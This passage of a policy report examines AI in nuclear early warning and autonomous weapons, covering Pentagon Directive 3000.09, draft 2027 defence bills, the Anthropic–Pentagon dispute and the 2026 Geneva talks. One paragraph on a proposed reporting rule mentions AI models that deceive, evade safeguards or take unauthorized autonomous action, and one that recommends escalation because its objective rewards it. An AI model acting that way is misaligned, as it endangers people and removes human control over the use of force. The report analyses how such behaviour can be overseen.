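Software that compared each detection with the position of the sun and clouds might have explained the 1983 alarm within seconds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* suggests that AI could give leaders more time by processing large volumes of satellite, radar and other signals. Karim's *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, acknowledged that AI might identify threats more accurately but warned that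 its speed could leave people less time to deliberate.

Whether leaders gain time depends partly on how far away the missiles start. Suppose satellites need two minutes to detect a launch, officers and staff need ten to assess it and prepare options, and crews need five to launch in reply. Suppose also that AI cuts the ten minutes to four.

| Flight time of the incoming missiles | Leader's time without AI | Leader's time with AI |
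|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 13 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 12 minutes | None | 1 minute |

AI gives the leader six more minutes to think during the longer flight. During the shorter one, the leader would otherwise have to wait until the missiles landed before launching. AI makes an earlier launch possible, but only if the leader decides within a minute. Military planners who value that option may come to build their plans around it.

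Mistakes can remain as frequent even when AI reduces false alarms, if officers come to trust the warning system more. Suppose a system gives a false alarm once in 1,000 nights, and officers believe 5 percent of these alarms. They will pass on a false report of an attack about once in 20,000 nights. If AI reduces false alarms to one in 10,000 nights, but officers trust the improved system so much that they believe half of them, they will still pass on a false report about once in 20,000 nights. Training with simulated false alarms could keep officers sceptical, though the Patriot crews' training in 2003 had neglected this.

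Developers also have no recordings of a large nuclear attack to train a model on. They have to use missile tests and simulations, which might not have included the alignment of sun, satellite and cloud that caused the false alarm in 1983. Given unfamiliar data like that, a model may report a high probability of attack without a reason that anyone can check within five minutes. Petrov could question his system's warning because he understood some of its weaknesses.

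Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, considers some of these risks inherent in machine learning, although he sees benefits in tasks such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance. Engineers usually have time to notice a bad maintenance forecast. In nuclear decision-making, the benefits and risks are harder to separate because both come from the same technical properties, according to the European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025). The speed that saves six minutes in the example also leaves less time to question the result.

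Small errors can also combine. Shanahan warns in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but not enough, and thinks there may be no better case for precaution.

### Turning the pledge into operating rules

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. One such safeguard would be a rule against treating a warning as confirmed until a second, independent channel supports it. Suppose that on a tense night the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000. Satellites detect 99 percent of attacks and give a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Radars detect 95 percent of attacks and wrongly confirm one in 1,000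 of the satellites' false alarms.

| What the officer knows | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| The satellites have given an alarm | 9% |
| Radars have independently confirmed it | 99% |
| Radars should have seen the missiles by now but haven't | 0.5% |
| A second program has "confirmed" it from the same satellite data and repeats any error | 9% |

The last row shows how AI could undo the rule without anyone noticing. If one model processes both the satellite and radar data, a single error can appear in both, and the leader may believe there is a 99 percent chance of an attack when the evidence supports only 9 percent. Officers should therefore see each channel's result before any software combines them. After 1983, the Soviet Union improved its checks by comparing detections with those of a satellite in a different kind of orbit.

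Governments could also ban AI from particular tasks. A bill in the US Congress would keep it out of launch decisions, and NTI considers fully autonomous nuclear weapons highly risky because current technology struggles to identify objects reliably and withstand cyberattacks. A ban could also cover an earlier step, the final assessment of whether an alarm is real. Alternatively, a government could use software to question an alarm but not to confirm one. An enemy that knew this might try to make a real attack look like a fault, so a government could safely adopt the rule only if enough of its forces would survive a first strike.

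A minimum decision time depends on the same condition. A government might forbid any launch order within, say, 30 minutes of the first warning, giving officials time to receive radar reports and telephone the other capital. But many missiles would arrive sooner, so the government would have to accept that it might be hit before it replied. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation, partly to reduce miscalculation. Lin likewise wants governments to judge the risks of AI within their wider nuclear posture. The same warning program is far more dangerous in a force that plans to launch before impact than in one that plans to wait.

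The Arms Control Association also wants military officials to report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits of their safeguards. Rivals will have trouble checking these reports. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify that humans control their rivals' nuclear weapons, and few governments would let foreign inspectors study their warning software. Also, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026.

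States could still tell each other, without giving away secrets, which tasks they have barred AI from doing and what they mean by "informing" a decision. They could also tell each other about false alarms once the danger has passed. The Soviet Union kept Petrov's alarm secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s, so for years American engineers had no reason to check their own satellites for the same fault.

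## What do current laws and policies require?

Most existing limits on military AI are voluntary rules that governments write for their own forces and can change without anyone else's consent. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, is among the most detailed. Because it is a policy, not a law, a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In 2026 members of Congress tried to put parts of it into law.

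### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first published its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and last updated it in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Its central rule requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule doesn't require anyone to approve each attack, and it permits weapons that choose their own targets after a person activates them. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the directive as requiring human oversight of autonomous weapons, which makes it sound stricter than it is. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also points out that the key phrase has lacked a clear definition.

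The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning uses of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to civilians. The definition covers the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. It doesn't cover the Tomahawks in Bosnia, because NATO's planners hit the site they meant to and misjudged only how Serb leaders would react. The boats in the strait are harder to classify because each fired at a vessel that met conditions its own navy had approved. A lawyer could therefore call every shot intended, even though no officer wanted a firefight. The directive thus addresses much accidental escalation but hardly any inadvertent escalation.

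The directive requires a weapon to stop or ask for input if it can't finish within its intended time and area, which is also a sensible default for a weapon that has lost its link. But the rule takes effect only when the weapon is about to exceed those limits, so a cease-fire before then doesn't trigger it. The directive also sets few requirements for the objective itself, and doesn't require anyone to check whether a ship's settings still reflect a minister's wish to avoid a war.

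Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A similar group reviews each weapon again before the military fields it. They check for a legal review and realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts. Acton wanted to make the under secretary for policy responsible for inadvertent escalation, so the subject could come up. But the criteria concern reliability, safety and the law of war, so an official who asked how Beijing would interpret a new weapon would be going beyond them.

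Some weapons don't need this senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks. Another covers supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels against objects such as missiles or other drones. Both exemptions make sense when a crew has only seconds to react. But two navies might both be able to put supervised defensive weapons on unmanned boats without the review, even though automated defences can easily trigger each other.

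The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review when there is an urgent military need. Congress has started to monitor these decisions. The research institute LawAI lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable parts of the 2026 defence act, and an earlier act requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In June 2026, Representative Ilhan Omar proposed an amendment that would require those reports to assess whether human commanders remain responsible for targeting (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Congress can learn from such reports which weapons the Pentagon has approved, but the reports don't prevent a weapon from firing.

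The directive governs weapons, so its largest gap is decision-support software, such as a program that proposes targets or drafts a plan for an officer to approve. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon revise the directive to include systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". He explained that planners now ask AI which targets to attack and with what, as well as how to hit them.

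This revision could do more about escalation than another rule on when a weapon may fire, because planning software shapes the options before an officer sees them. A reviewer could ask whether the software ever recommends waiting, or whether it detects when a target serves an enemy's nuclear forces. But the committee's proposal lets the Pentagon decide what the new guidelines cover, and the Pentagon could limit them to civilian harm.

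### The order to move faster

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The order doesn't seem to have removed the rule on human judgment, which Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) still described as existing policy in mid-July.

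Adopting weapons faster can weaken the review process even if its rules stay the same. Suppose officials can properly examine 12 new weapons a year and now receive 10. If they start receiving 20, eight weapons a year will have to wait, get a hurried review or go ahead under a waiver. More reviewers would solve the problem, but only if the armed forces hired and trained them before the weapons arrived.

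In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets the timetable. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command initially operational by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, without it Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

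The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that fighting should cost the enemy more than it costs the United States. The mission statement doesn't mention human control or escalation, but mission statements are short, and Directive 3000.09 would apply to the command's weapons anyway. A single headquarters could even reduce one danger by testing how Army, Navy and Air Force drones behave when they meet the same simulated enemy, which is difficult when each service runs its own programme.

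In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee made a similar proposal, which would let the Pentagon create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, its commander would be the main authority for operational tests of such systems. An officer whose success depends on fielding drones quickly would then help decide whether they were ready.

### The Senate committee's rules

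The Senate committee finished its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy, five days after Trump's order. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI and also tries to define the human role more closely. Under the text that the Arms Control Association describes, autonomous weapons and military AI would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and to intervene or shut them down
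- include fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets
- comply with international law, treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The committee also strengthened the wording on judgment. The directive requires a design that allows people to exercise judgment, while the committee's text would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon with an excellent display that its operator never looked at could meet the directive's design rule, but it should fail the committee's requirement.

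The text could cover escalation mainly through the duty to obey rules of engagement. A commander can use those rules to forbid shots across a border or to reserve the decision to first use a new weapon for a minister, and the machine would then have to comply. But the text leaves it to the commander to think of such thresholds. The bill also has separate sections on oversight of rules of engagement and on a strategy for crisis management in the South China Sea, according to the contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The committee was clearly thinking about crises, but it addressed them far from the sections on AI.

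#### What counts as a risk?

The committee's language largely follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. The bill attempts to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" for weapons. Level 1 covers weapons that would pose little or no risk to human life or safety if they failed to act as designed, and level 2 covers those that would pose a moderate or high risk.

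The bill's levels sort systems by the risk to the department's own personnel and to civilians, not by how much judgment a person must exercise. A drone whose mistake could start a war without directly hurting anyone might therefore be at level 1. The bill also doesn't specify whether a person at level 2 must choose the target, approve it or only be able to stop the attack. The five levels that Amoroso and Tamburrini describe do specify this.

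The Coons–Reed bill's exemptions are broader than the directive's. Under the directive, a supervised weapon that defends an unmanned boat can skip the senior review but still has to meet the rules on design and testing. The bill would exempt the same weapon from its oversight policy, reviews and tests, although the directive might still apply. The bill would separately ban lethal force without appropriate human judgment, but that ban would not cover a battle between unmanned boats in which no one is killed. Unarmed platforms are also exempt, so the bill would not regulate a surveillance drone that strayed over a rival's coast.

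It also changes who does the reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering would verify each system and consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before the military fielded it. The under secretary for policy has no named role. If the committee's version kept this arrangement, the law would leave out the official best placed to ask how another government might react.

#### Testing and records

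The testing requirements are the part of the Coons–Reed bill that comes closest to addressing the problem of the boats. They call for realistic tests that include possible enemy actions, and for an "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that appears only when a system is running. Testers could meet these requirements by running their boats against software that imitates a rival's and checking whether exchanges escalate, but they could also meet them by checking only for missed targets and crashes.

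An approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". That is reasonable for a missile with a new battery, but riskier for a language model, which can behave very differently after a small change. Suppose a supplier updates a model every month, and each update has a 2 percent chance of making it noticeably more likely to recommend an attack. The chance of at least one such change in three years is about 52 percent. The bill calls for further tests after changes, as the Pentagon's director of operational testing sees fit. But the Pentagon asked Congress to cut the budget of that director's office by two thirds in the same year, according to the Arms Control Association.

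After a strike like the one on the Minab school, records of target selection would help investigators establish whether software had proposed the target and what information it had used. The committee also wants an incident repository that tracks system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses would be especially useful for studying escalation because there have been few real clashes between automated forces. If two groups of boats jammed each other for ten minutes and then separated, engineers could study the logs and correct the rules. But the incident might not qualify unless the Pentagon defined a near miss to include it, because the boats would have behaved as designed and hit nothing.

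A further section would make large AI contractors report deception, evasion of safeguards and "unauthorized autonomous action" by their models. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million that spend heavily on research or use a model from a company that does. They would have 72 hours to notify the defence secretary of an acute national security risk. The rule would clearly cover a model that attacked without permission, but it might not cover one that recommended escalation because its objective rewarded doing so, since that model would have done what its users asked.

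#### The ban on nuclear decisions

The committee's text would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike the rest of the text, this ban would protect a specific threshold regardless of a commander's rules of engagement. It would give legal force to part of what American presidents have pledged. But like the narrowest of those pledges, it would cover only the decision, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. The committee did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons.

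### Has any of this become law?

By 8 December 2026, none of these rules had become law. The committee sent its bill, S. 4784, to the full Senate on 15 June. A month later, a motion to end debate on whether to take up the bill failed by getting 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The full House passed its own version, and in mid-October *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared it with the Senate committee's.

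Smith (2026) reports in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 8 December. The bill still needed the approval of both chambers and the president's signature. Its sections on research and testing include autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels and a provision on deputy directors of operational testing. Those sections don't include the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons, but the rules were much further into the June bill, so they could still appear elsewhere in the final text.

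Other members of Congress wanted stricter rules. In July, two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios, the bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. Because these are alternatives, an operator who watched the weapon without approving its targets could satisfy the requirement. The bill exempts missile defence.

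Its more original proposal is to require commanders, for five years, to check every AI-generated target against a source that doesn't use AI. This would help when software had misread a picture, but it would not necessarily have helped at Minab, where the military's main database was out of date. Requiring a recent source would have been more useful there, whether or not that source used AI.

### Who may set a system's limits?

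All these proposals concern limits that a government sets for itself. Anthropic tried to set limits as a supplier by seeking assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and by the summer the two sides were fighting two court cases, as the trade publication MeriTalk noted.

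A developer has good reasons to limit military use of its model by contract. It usually knows better than its customers where the model fails, and it may not want to sell the model for a use it considers unsafe. Tests before a sale also can't cover every crisis in which an armed force might use the model. If the law doesn't forbid a dangerous use, a contract may be the only way to forbid it.

The government has good reasons to refuse. Voters can remove a president who misuses force but not a company's directors. Commanders who bought software from five suppliers might have to follow five sets of rules, and could discover during a crisis that one program would carry out an order that another refused. In court, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

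The courts reached different results under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation 2–1, with the majority accepting the government's security argument. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

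The California court protected a company from punishment for its speech, and the appeals court let the government treat a supplier it distrusts as a risk. Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to accept a supplier's conditions, forbids a company from proposing them, or decides who should set the limits on a military system.

The security argument raises a problem for testing. If a supplier can change a model after delivery, the military's test results may no longer apply to the model it is using. Even a change meant to make the model more cautious could be dangerous during a missile attack. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing on the model's version and limits before delivery and giving the military control of the installed copy. But that wouldn't have ended this dispute, because the government objected to any restrictions.

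A ban on autonomous weapons also wouldn't have limited most of Claude's possible influence on escalation. Claude could still have suggested hundreds of targets or recommended a threat, as long as an officer made the final decision. And a condition in one company's contract doesn't bind its competitors, so the Pentagon could use a model with no such limits.

### The 2026 Review Conference

An international agreement could restrain the boats on the other side of the strait, which contracts and American law cannot do. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Jurist reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty at the Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. The parties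 agreed only that experts would draft an instrument by the end of 2028, and left open whether it would be binding.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding agreement. A majority of the participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counts all 98 as supporters. Jurist describes the same states more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

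The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. That fits its domestic approach, in which the Pentagon decides how much human judgment is appropriate for each weapon. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections. It also cited an earlier paper in which it insisted that the talks balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

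The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has called for bans on those whose effects their users can't adequately predict and those that target people. It would allow others only with limits on their targets, duration, area and scale of use, and with human supervisors who can intervene. On 18 November, its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. After the conference, the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward".

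#### How the draft compares with the American text

In a 2023 report adopted by consensus, the expert group accepted that states must, when necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and train its users. The group's later drafts linked such limits to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The table compares this approach with the Coons–Reed bill and the ICRC's proposals.

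| | Coons–Reed bill | Expert group's texts | ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and consistent monitoring | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch off |
| Time and area | Must match the commander's intentions; otherwise the weapon stops or asks | Limited when necessary | Always limited |
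| Scale of use | No specific limit | Limited when necessary | Always limited |
| Weapons that target people | Allowed | Allowed if lawful | Banned |

The American text goes further on testing and specifies more clearly what a weapon should do when it can't stay within its limits. The international texts handle scale better because they include a cap on the number of attacks, which can stop a runaway exchange. The Coons–Reed bill, which refers to other "operational parameters" besides time and area, would allow an American commander to add such a cap but wouldn't require it.

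Like the American rules, the international texts mainly address unlawful harm. They do not require a state to consider whether a lawful attack on a radar might look like the start of a nuclear strike. Humanitarian rules could encourage navies to use autonomous weapons where the risk of escalation is high. The ICRC wants to confine these weapons to places without civilians, and an empty stretch of disputed sea meets that condition. Rival navies also meet in such waters with few witnesses, and both may feel free to leave their machines in automatic mode.

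In 1972, the American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks by aiming guns and missile launchers at each other's ships, because crews might mistake the gesture for a real attack. The software on an unmanned boat can make the same mistake when a rival switches on its targeting radar. Two navies could extend the 1972 rule to cover this case without waiting for the other 126 parties in Geneva to agree.
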